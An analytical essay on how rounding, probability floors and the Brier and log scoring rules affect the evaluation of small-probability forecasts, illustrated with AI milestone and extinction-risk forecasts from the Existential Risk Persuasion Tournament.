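Gregory Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that failing to detect a loss from rounding doesn't show that there was none. The measured losses grow as the rounding gets coarser and as the forecasters get better. Lewis thinks that as the rounding gets finer, the losses probably keep shrinking smoothly below what the tests can detect. He finds it implausible that a forecaster's mind instead contains a fixed set of probabilities spaced at round numbers.

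He adds that a digit can be informative even if it is unreliable. Nobody can consistently tell 42% from 43%, but events given 43% may still happen slightly more often. Even a forecaster who thinks in steps of five points might be torn between 10% and 15%, lean towards 10%, and say 12%. If 10% has a 60% chance of being right and 15% has a 40% chance, then 12% is the best summary, and rounding it to 10% adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

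The sample-size calculation supports Lewis, since a study with a few hundred questions would usually fail to detect even a perfect forecaster's loss from rounding to tenths. His claim that rounding shouldn't improve accuracy is less convincing. It is true of calibrated forecasts, but ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts were not calibrated, and rounding improved them. He also says that going from percentages to tenths loses half the information. That is about right for the amount of information needed to write a forecast down, but it doesn't measure how much people learn about the event from it.

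Wrongly keeping or wrongly dropping the last digit of a percentage makes little difference to a forecaster's score. Suppose the forecaster can do no better than tenths, and the last digit only adds a random error of up to five percentage points in either direction. Keeping that digit then worsens the average score by about 0.0008, the same amount as dropping a digit that is exactly right.

Lewis considers the objection that such a small gain isn't worth bothering with. On this view, if a charity would fund famine prevention at a 12% risk of famine but not at 10%, its analysis is too fragile to trust. He answers that a fragile result is a good reason to research the risk further, and that if there is no time for that, the unrounded number is still the best available guess. He suggests keeping the 12% and adding how much it would be likely to change with more work, for example by six points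 after another five hours. Readers couldn't learn this from a rounded 10%, which could be a careful estimate or a hasty one.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding is an unreliable test of precision when there are few forecasts. If an event happens, rounding 75% up to 77% improves the score by luck, and a few such cases can hide a real loss of accuracy.

One proposed alternative is to add random noise to the forecasts. The method converts each probability to log odds, adds a random amount, converts the result back to a probability and computes the log score. Repeating this many times gives an average score for that width of noise. The method then widens the noise until the average score is 0.01 nats worse than the original forecasts' score. That width is the estimate of precision, and a smaller width is meant to indicate more precise forecasts.

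Rough estimates for four sets of forecasts, in natural log odds, are:

| Forecasts | Width of noise |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, surveys | 1.50 |
| PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions | 1.32 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | 1.28 |
| Metaculus | 1.19 |

Noise with a width of 1.5 is large. It can move a forecast of 50% anywhere from 32% to 68%, and a forecast of 1% anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1%.

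Readers of the proposal objected that the estimate depends on how much loss one is willing to accept, and that 0.01 nats is arbitrary. The estimate also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, noise can improve a forecast that is badly wrong. One reader imagined two people who give the same probability of drawing a red marble from an urn, one because she watched the marbles go in and the other on a whim. They get the same score whatever happens, so forecasts and outcomes alone could not show that her digits are justified and his are not.

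That last objection is strongest for a single draw. Over many urns, the guesser's forecasts would match the outcomes less well. But with log-odds noise and the log score, even a long record wouldn't help. The difference between a forecast's log scores for "yes" and "no" is exactly its log odds. Noise that is symmetric around zero doesn't change the average log odds, so it worsens both scores by the same amount:

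average worsening ≈ p(1 − p) × width² / 24

The formula doesn't use outcomes, so reversing every outcome in the Metaculus data would make the forecasts terrible but leave the estimated precision at about 1.19. Any set of forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have an estimated precision of about 1.2, even if the forecasters had picked their numbers at random. The differences in the table therefore reflect how extreme the forecasts are. They are not evidence about whether the finer distinctions carry information, or that log odds are the right scale for measuring it.

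### How far the results apply to AI milestones

The rounding study is better evidence, but it covers short-range forecasts, made on average 76 days before the question closed. LEAP's experts looked about 28 months ahead, roughly eleven times as far, when they considered whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't describe forecasts over several years.

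The 2015 draft reports separate results for forecasts made at least 83 days before closing. With seven equal bins, the superforecasters' median loss was 5.6% on these forecasts, compared with 9.9% on all their forecasts. In absolute terms the two losses are nearly the same, roughly 0.0029 and 0.0033, because the superforecasters' median Brier score was higher on the longer-range forecasts (0.052, compared with 0.033 on all their forecasts). For all forecasters together, the median loss at longer range was 0.7% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither result is much evidence about forecasts of a milestone in 2030 or 2040.

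The tournament also did not compare answer scales. Everyone gave numerical probabilities, and the researchers rounded them afterwards. Forecasters limited to tenths from the start might have thought about the questions differently.

The study's rounding tests also couldn't measure whether distinguishing 1% from 0.1% adds information, because the finest scale was whole percentages and the log scores treated every 0% as 1%. The study therefore can't show whether the gap between Metaculus's 0.5% for mind uploading before AGI and its 1% for human extinction within five years of AGI reflects a real difference in knowledge.

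## How the scores rank rival forecasts of an unlikely event

When none of the available forecasts is exactly right, the Brier and log scores can rank different ones as best, and for unlikely events the difference can be extreme. This led Stephen Jewson, of the risk-modelling firm RMS, to argue that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score altogether.

### A forecast of 0% against one of 25%

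Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, imagined an event that always has a 10% chance of happening. One forecaster says 0% every time and another says 25%. Here is how they fare, with an honest 10% for comparison:

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
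| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.398 |

The 0% forecast has the better expected Brier score, by 0.0125. Jewson thinks this ranking is plainly wrong. He calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, while the 25% forecast at least gives an unlikely event a lowish probability. He suggests that people intuitively compare small probabilities by their ratio rather than their difference.

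Jewson instead recommends the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to each actual outcome. Its logarithm is the sum of the forecaster's log scores with the sign reversed, so he is in effect recommending the log score. His claim that it favors the 25% forecast in every sample is slightly too strong. If the event never happens, which has a 35% chance in ten trials, the 0% forecast gets a perfect score under either rule.

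The log score can rank a forecast that is too high above one that is too low, even when the low forecast isn't zero. If the true probability is 10%, a forecast of 25% has a better expected log score than a forecast of 1%, or any other forecast below about 2.3%. Forecasts between about 2.3% and 25% score better than 25%.

### Is the Brier score's ranking a mistake?

The Brier score does little to discourage forecasts of zero. Someone who believes 1% and reports 0% worsens their expected score by only 0.0001. Jewson makes a stronger complaint, that the Brier score will "over-encourage prediction of very small or zero probabilities". That isn't true for a forecaster who believes 10%, since reporting 10% gives the best expected score in the table and reporting 0% worsens it by 0.01.

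His objection to the ranking is harder to answer, because both forecasts are wrong and propriety doesn't settle which is better. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example with a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes and two imperfect forecasts, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. Of four strictly proper rules, two score the wide forecast better, one scores the narrow forecast better and one scores them equally. The Brier score ranks forecasts by their error in percentage points, so it ranks the 0% forecast, which is ten points out, above the 25% forecast, which is fifteen points out.

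Whether a forecast ten points too low is really better than one fifteen points too high depends on what people use the forecast for. Suppose the event would cause a £1 million loss, which a precaution would prevent. At a true probability of 10%, the precaution is worth buying at any price below £100,000. Someone who trusts the 0% forecast never buys it, even at those prices. Someone who trusts the 25% forecast buys it at any price below £250,000, and so overpays when it costs more than £100,000.

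If the precaution's price is equally likely to be anything from zero to £1 million, a buyer who trusts the 0% forecast wastes £5,000 on average, and one who trusts the 25% forecast wastes £11,250. Doubling these amounts and expressing them in millions of pounds gives 0.01 and 0.0225, which is exactly how much each forecast worsens the expected Brier score. The Brier score therefore ranks forecasts by how much money they would waste on average for a buyer who is equally likely to face any price in that range.

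The log score weights prices differently. If c is the price of a precaution as a fraction of the loss, its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as the price approaches zero. This suits a buyer who is mostly offered protection that costs either very little or nearly as much as the disaster. For that buyer, never taking a precaution is ruinous, and Jewson's ranking is right. In the earlier example of a £1 million precaution against a £500 million accident, c is 0.002 and the weight is about 501, compared with 4 for a precaution that breaks even at 50%.

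Jewson wanted a general-purpose score for users who don't know in advance what decision they face. He set aside those who do, since they can judge forecasts by the results of that decision. But a general-purpose score still depends on an assumption about which decisions will come up, and neither rule's assumption is right for all users. His example shows that the Brier score is a poor guide for people who must decide about cheap protection, but not that the score can't be trusted at all.

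Jewson's second example is less damaging to the Brier score than he thinks. The event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and the rival forecasts are 0% and 0.25%. The Brier score still ranks 0% first, and Jewson says the problem becomes more striking as events become rarer. But the gap between the expected scores is 0.00000125, ten thousand times smaller than in his first example, and would be too small to notice in an average over several questions.

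Du has a different argument for the log score, which is that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Other rules can reward a forecaster for how they spread their probability over things that didn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% to an AI milestone arriving in 2025 and 60% to 2026, while another gives 35% to 2025 and 32.5% to each of the next two years. If it arrives in 2025, the first forecaster gave more probability to what happened but gets the worse Brier score, 0.72 against 0.63, when the squared errors are added up over the three years. This can't happen with a yes-or-no question, because the probability of "yes" fixes the probability of "no". Both rules then depend only on the probability given to the outcome, so Du's argument gives no reason to choose between them.

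### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022, provides a real example of disagreement about unlikely AI milestones. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of their own type. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The combined groups debated the questions again and resubmitted their forecasts.

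FRI offered prizes for good written rationales and for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody could wait for the outcomes of questions about later dates, so the organizers used "reciprocal scoring", as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with FRI. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. Despite these incentives, neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

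By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* singles out four AI results that surprised both groups. Three are scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students.

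The table shows the probability that each group gave to the outcome that occurred. The scores are calculated as if each had been a yes-or-no question that resolved "yes":

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Brier, superforecasters | Brier, experts | Log, superforecasters | Log, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.823 | 0.618 | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.861 | 0.563 | 2.63 | 1.39 |
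| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.638 | 0.319 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.955 | 0.835 | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.819 | 0.584 | 2.60 | 1.55 |

The experts did better on all four questions under both rules. The rules had to agree, because on a single yes-or-no question both give a better score to whoever assigned the outcome more probability. Anyone who had said 50% each time would have beaten both groups, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

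### The Olympiad forecasts, exact and rounded

The Olympiad question has the lowest probabilities of the four, so it is the one where the choice of scale matters most. If both groups had used the tenths scale, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have become 0% and the experts' 8.6% would have become 10%:

| Forecast | Brier if AI wins gold | Brier if it doesn't | Log if AI wins gold | Log if it doesn't |
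|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.023 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.0074 | 2.45 | 0.090 |
| Superforecasters, rounded to 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Experts, rounded to 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.105 |

Rounding worsens the superforecasters' Brier score on this question by 0.045. Over all four AI questions, it slightly improves their average, from 0.819 to 0.815, because their MATH and MMLU forecasts both round up to 10%. Under the log score, the one forecast that rounds to zero makes their average infinite.

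If no AI system had reached gold level, the superforecasters would have scored better, but by a much smaller margin. Suppose the superforecasters kept giving 2.3% and the experts 8.6% on a long series of similar questions. Under the Brier score, each event would put the experts ahead by 0.119 and each non-event would reduce that lead by 0.0069, so the superforecasters would need about 17 non-events to make up for one event. Under the log score, they would need about 20.

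The groups would tie under the Brier score if the events happened about 5.5% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts, and under the log score if they happened about 4.8% of the time. The two scores would rank the groups differently only if the rate fell between those figures. At 5%, for example, the superforecasters would do better on the Brier score and the experts on the log score.

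Rounding to tenths makes that gap much wider. The Brier tie moves only from 5.5% to 5%, but the log tie falls to zero, because the rounded 0% loses if the event has any chance of happening. Jewson's example works the same way. His forecasts of 0% and 25% tie at 12.5% under the Brier score, and his true probability of 10% is just below that, so the Brier score favors the 0%. If his first forecaster had said 5% instead, both rules would have ranked that forecast ahead of the 25%.

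### How much weight the AI results can bear

None of the four was a yes-or-no question. Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) shows that XPT participants gave probability distributions for the MATH and MMLU scores AI would reach, and FRI's chart of the Olympiad forecasts plots the year in which AI would win gold. Someone had to convert these distributions into a single probability for "the achieved outcome", and FRI's summary doesn't explain how.

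The method could make a large difference. If 9.3% is the probability of a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, the superforecasters thought such rapid progress unlikely. If it is the probability of a narrow range around the actual score, 9.3% might be a reasonable forecast, since a forecaster who considers ten ranges equally likely gives each one only 10%. A figure as small as 2.3% is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the participants supplied only a few points on their distributions, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, the probabilities beyond those points depend on how the analyst extended the curve. A different extension could easily turn 2% into 1%. If the event happened, that change would add 0.69 nats to the forecast's log score but only 0.02 to its Brier score.

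Scoring a group's average forecast can also give a different result from averaging its members' scores. If half of the superforecasters had said 0.1% and half 4.5%, their average forecast of 2.3% would get a log score of 3.77, but their individual log scores would average 5.00. Their individual Brier scores would average 0.955, almost exactly the same as the Brier score of the average forecast. The log score in the table may therefore be better than a typical superforecaster's, if the individual forecasts were spread out.

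There was evidence before 2024 that the superforecasters' MATH forecasts were too low. Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had been collecting and making forecasts of the same benchmarks, noted that in the XPT's first stage their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, meaning they saw only about a 5% chance that AI would score higher than that within two years. The language model Minerva had already reached 50% in July 2022, around when they submitted these forecasts, and by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. The superforecasters raised their numbers later in the tournament, but in August 2023 Metaculus still put a 25% chance on the 2024 MATH score exceeding their revised 95th percentile, and a 50% chance on MMLU doing so. For the experts' 95th percentiles the chances were 15% and 30%, closer to 5% but still well above it.

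The Olympiad result is weaker evidence than the gold medals might suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder. With a slightly different set of problems, the outcome might have been "no", and the superforecasters' log score would have been 0.023 instead of 3.77. Their probability could still have been too low, but one exam can't show by how much.

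FRI presents these four questions because their outcomes were surprising, and choosing questions that way favors whichever group gave more probability to unexpected events. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the superforecasters were more accurate on two of FRI's climate questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology.

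Over all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always gives a very low probability can look excellent on such questions until one of the events happens.

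The forecasts are also old. According to Hadshar's post, forecasters could make changes until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most people had not yet used a chatbot of that kind, so the 2.3% is weak evidence of how superforecasters would answer now. Later forecasters have done better on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right for two difficult benchmarks and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

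A similar question that remains open in the tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be better by 2.20 nats, compared with 1.32 on the Olympiad question. On the tenths scale, the superforecasters' forecast would again round to 0%, and their penalty would be infinite.

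### What a floor does to the log score

Setting a lowest permitted probability limits the logarithmic score's penalty to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the lowest permitted probability is 1%, the worst possible score on a single question is 4.61.

The floor then decides how severely to punish a zero. The table takes the rounded Olympiad forecasts and replaces the superforecasters' 0% with various floors, leaving the experts at 10%. The third column shows how many non-events the superforecasters would need to make up for one event. The last shows the most that a floor can add to the expected log score of someone whose true belief is below it:

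| Floor | Log score if the event happens | Non-events needed per event | Largest expected loss for an honest forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | no number is enough | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 66 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 44 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 24 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 13 | 0.051 |

Each tenfold cut in the floor adds 2.30 nats to the worst possible score and makes the honest forecaster's largest loss about ten times smaller. The forecasts and outcomes don't determine how low the floor should be. If events happened 3% of the time, the superforecasters would rank ahead with a floor of 1% but behind with a floor of 0.1%, even though their forecasts were the same. Anyone comparing average log scores from two tournaments should therefore check that both used the same floor.

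When forecasters believe a probability is below the floor, their best permitted answer is the floor. Like rounding, this can help overconfident forecasters. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% improves the average log score if such events happen more than about 0.39% of the time, or once in 256 questions. A well-calibrated forecaster would score slightly worse on almost every question, and the rare gains wouldn't make up for it. It would take a very long record to tell whether a forecaster is overconfident or well calibrated.

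A floor on probabilities can do more harm by hiding information than by worsening scores. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, while the AI experts' was 0.02%, two hundred times as high. A floor of 1% would have raised both to 1%. Whichever group was right, this would have worsened its expected log score by only about 0.01 nats, but readers would have seen no disagreement between the groups and a risk at least fifty times as high as either group's median. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the same floor would have shrunk an eightfold difference to a threefold one.

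A floor that raised a 0.1% forecast to 1% would also lead the buyer in the earlier example to pay for a precaution that isn't worth its price.

An organizer can avoid this by recording whatever forecasters enter and applying the floor only when calculating scores. The two extinction forecasts would then stay distinct in the data. But every answer below the floor would get the same score, so the rule would still be proper but no longer strictly proper. A forecaster who believed 0.02% would get the same score by typing 0%, so the scoring would give them no reason to work out which was closer to the truth.

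## How many outcomes it takes to check a small probability

Checking a small probability against a forecaster's record takes many similar forecasts. If none of the predicted events happen, it takes about 300 independent questions to reject a probability of 1% as too high, and about 3,000 to reject 0.1%. AI milestones depend on one another, so they provide fewer independent tests than there are milestones.

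### The lowest group on a calibration chart

A common way to display calibration is to sort forecasts into ten groups (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and draw one point for each. The point's horizontal position is the group's average forecast, and its vertical position is the share of the group's events that happened. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the points lie close to the diagonal.

Suppose Cleo gives 2% to each of a hundred events, while Dev gives 0.1% to fifty of them and 3.9% to the other fifty. Both average 2%, so they appear as the same point on a calibration plot that groups all these forecasts into one bin. If two of the events happen, both look perfectly calibrated.

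The chart looks the same whether Dev separated the nearly impossible events from the merely unlikely ones or split them at random. If he split them at random and every event has a 2% chance, the events he put at 0.1% happen twenty times as often as he said.

Checking which two events happened helps a little. If Dev's probabilities are right, both events come from the half he put at 3.9% about 95% of the time, compared with 25% if his split is random. Finding both in that half therefore favors his probabilities by slightly less than 4 to 1, which is only suggestive evidence.

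Using more groups near zero would separate Dev's forecasts, but each group would contain fewer events. Even Cleo's single point is unreliable with a hundred forecasts. If all her forecasts are exactly right, there is a 13% chance that none of the events happens and a 5% chance that five or more do.

### Deriving the sample sizes

Suppose a forecaster gives the same small probability p to n independent events. If p is right, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test at the 5% level rejects p as too high once that chance falls to 5% or less:

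(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. An event can also show that p is too low, if it comes early enough. The last column gives the largest number of questions among which a single event would reject p at the same level:

| Stated probability | Questions with no event needed to reject it as too high | Most questions among which one event rejects it as too low |
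|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | none |
| 2% | 149 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 51 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 512 |

The figures in the middle column apply only if none of the events happens. Even if the true probability of each event is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 299 happens. If exactly one happens, it takes 473 questions to reject a probability of 1%.

The whole XPT had only 172 questions. Rejecting the superforecasters' 0.0001% for human extinction from AI by 2030 as too high would take about three million questions with no event. Rejecting a probability also doesn't show which lower one is right. After 3,000 questions with no event, 0.1% looks too high, but 0.01% and 0.0001% both remain plausible.

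Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that rare events, by definition, provide little data for measuring calibration. A broader category provides more data, and Goodwin and Wright note that the number of terrorist attacks worldwide in a year is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. Similarly, a forecaster will build a record on "AI milestones given about 1%" faster than one on mathematics milestones alone, but the broader record mixes questions that may have little in common.

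### Ten thousand chances of an earthquake

Seismologists have studied the related problem of telling two small probabilities apart. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) divided a region into cells and considered forecasts of whether each cell would have at least one earthquake. In their simplest test, the true probability was 0.1% in every cell, which they chose because it was comparable to an estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. One forecast gave the correct 0.1%, and the other gave a third of that.

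They tried between 2,000 and 20,000 cells. For each possible number of earthquakes, they calculated a confidence interval for the difference between the two forecasts' average scores, and picked a winner only if the whole interval lay on one side of zero. They also reversed the roles, making the lower forecast the correct one. With 10,000 cells, the results were:

| True probability | Score | Correct forecast wins | No winner |
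|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 20.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.1% | Log | 30.3% | 69.6% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.033% | Log | 15.5% | 84.5% |

The wrong forecast won less than 0.1% of the time, so a result was trustworthy when there was one. But more than two times in three, 10,000 outcomes were too few to separate forecasts that differed by a factor of three, because earthquakes are so rare. The higher forecast implies about ten earthquakes in 10,000 cells, and the lower one implies three or four.

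The log score does better when 0.1% is correct because it favors the higher forecast after 12 earthquakes, while the Brier score needs 13. With 20,000 cells, the same method favors a correct 0.1% forecast 53% of the time under the log score and 36% under the Brier score. If the lower forecast is correct, the Brier score favors it 50% of the time and the log score 35%. The log score would need about 40,000 cells to favor a correct 0.1% forecast 80% of the time.

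The study focused on a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which an international project had used to rank earthquake forecasts. It treats forecasters as gamblers whose rewards depend on one another's forecasts. Serafini and colleagues compared the two forecasts by their winnings against a reference forecast that was five times too high. With 10,000 cells, the correct 0.1% practically never won, while the other forecast won 33% of the time. The score isn't proper when used this way, and more data would make the wrong result more likely.

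Serafini and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the expected amount of data could be enough to tell the forecasts apart. Organizers of AI tournaments could do the same before they promise to find out who is right about a 0.1% risk. Unlike the earthquake calculation, theirs would have to account for outcomes that aren't independent. Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is false even for earthquakes, which cluster in space and time.

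### Milestones that share causes

AI milestones cluster too, since cheaper computing or a better training method can bring many of them closer at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance this year of a breakthrough that would give each of 300 milestones a 20% chance of being reached, and that none will be reached without it. Each milestone then has a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.20), so a forecaster who says 1% for each is right.

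There is nevertheless a 95% chance that none of the 300 milestones arrives. If the milestones were independent, that result would be enough to reject the 1% forecasts, but here it is the most likely result. If the breakthrough does come, about 60 milestones will arrive together, and the 1% forecasts will look far too low. In effect, the 300 questions test only whether the breakthrough happens. If the breakthrough has a 5% chance each year, independent of other years, it would take 59 years without one to reject that figure.

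Real milestones aren't linked so tightly, but the links matter when judging a forecasting record. If the four surprising AI results in the XPT were independent, together they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. If faster progress in AI models led to all four, they may provide little more evidence than one result, and none of them alone favors the experts by as much as 4 to 1.

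Asking about the same milestone by 2027, 2028 and 2030 adds even less independent evidence, and recruiting more forecasters adds none. A tournament can include more independent tests by spreading its questions over unrelated subjects and many years, though success in predicting hydrogen prices may be weak evidence of skill in predicting AI.

### Will Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists?

The XPT's pending question about Bostrom and AGI by 2030, to which superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%, shows how unequal the evidence from "yes" and "no" can be. The weight of each answer is the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave it:

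- **Yes:** 9% / 1% = 9 to 1 in favor of the experts.
- **No:** 99% / 91% = about 1.09 to 1 in favor of the superforecasters.

Someone who starts out undecided between the two forecasts should be 90% confident in the experts' forecast after a "yes", but only 52% confident in the superforecasters' forecast after a "no". Balancing one "yes" would take 26 "no" answers on similar independent questions.

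For rarer events, a "no" is even weaker evidence about which forecast is better. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and domain experts put it at 0.35%, according to Hadshar. If no catastrophe happens, that favors the superforecasters' estimate by only 1.003 to 1.

The experts' 9% is also less reliable than it looks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that it is the median of only five people's forecasts, so it is one person's answer. The median for all the tournament's experts, including those from other fields, was 3%, from 12 to 15 people. If that is the right comparison, a "yes" favors the experts by only 3 to 1. Despite discussion, the spread of the five experts' estimates roughly tripled during the tournament, while the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42%.

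The outcome depends on what one philosopher says and how people interpret it. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* reports that Bostrom told the broadcaster that AI agents had become sentient, but it quotes him saying only that it is "not impossible" that some current systems have forms of consciousness. In another interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, Bostrom said that some systems had reached a level close to that of humans. In neither interview did he say that AGI exists, but a careless judge might decide that he had.

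Even a small risk of such a mistake matters when the forecasts are this low. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the judge records a "yes" when the right answer is "no", and neither group allowed for it. A recorded "yes" then favors the experts by about 3.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, because if the superforecasters' 1% is right, a recorded "yes" is more likely to be a mistake than a real event.

The tournament also asked about 2050, for which the superforecasters said 20.5% and the domain experts 46%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 2.2 to 1 and a "no" would favor the superforecasters by 1.5 to 1, so either answer would be useful, although a "no" can't be known until 2050.

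### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

If outcomes can't check a small probability, perhaps governments shouldn't rely on it. Two Princeton researchers make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to the use of these forecasts in public policy, not to forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to companies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

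1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them a justification for the number.
2. A forecaster can justify a number in only three ways: by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a reliable theory, or by having a record of good judgment.
3. No past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, for example, reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.
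4. No reliable theory gives the probability. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive from the amount of computation in a human brain, but their assumptions are shaky and don't address loss of control.
5. Personal judgments disagree too much. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.
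6. Track records can't settle the disagreement. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, the outcomes take too long, and the usual scores barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate tail risks.

There is little dispute that slow outcomes are a problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) made the same complaint about forecasting tournaments in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, three months before the XPT began, and added that good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

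The claim about scores is more doubtful. The Princeton researchers imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never reports less than 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

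These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one can easily get a harder set. In a tournament, they would usually answer the same questions, and all the luck on events with probabilities above 1% would cancel out. The calculation would then give about 100,000 questions under the log score and about 80,000 under the Brier score. Only about a thousand of these, the ones with true probabilities below 1%, would affect the comparison.

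No AI tournament has asked a thousand independent tail questions, so the practical point still holds. But exaggeration can sometimes be detected, although the Princeton researchers claim it can't. In their own example, a forecaster says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If someone did that on 299 independent questions, almost certainly none of the events would happen, and that record would be enough to reject the 1% figure.

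They also argue that the log score encourages forecasters to exaggerate. They say an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, because the score penalizes a probability that is too low so heavily. Their own footnote gives the correct rule, which is to report the average. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right should report 0.37%. This is well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because over many such cases the events would happen 0.37% of the time.

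#### Building a small probability from parts

We can sometimes check a small probability without a long record of the event itself. Goodwin and Wright's example is the UK national lottery, in which each set of numbers had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of being drawn. We can accept that figure without watching three times that many draws. Asteroid impacts are a less clear-cut case, but the Princeton researchers accept them as an exception to their argument. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe.

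Testing each step separately can take far fewer trials than testing the whole sequence. Suppose an AI accident requires three failures in a row, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. The accident then has a 0.1% chance. Rejecting that figure directly would take 2,995 trials, while rejecting 10% takes 29 trials for any one of the failures, or 87 for all three.

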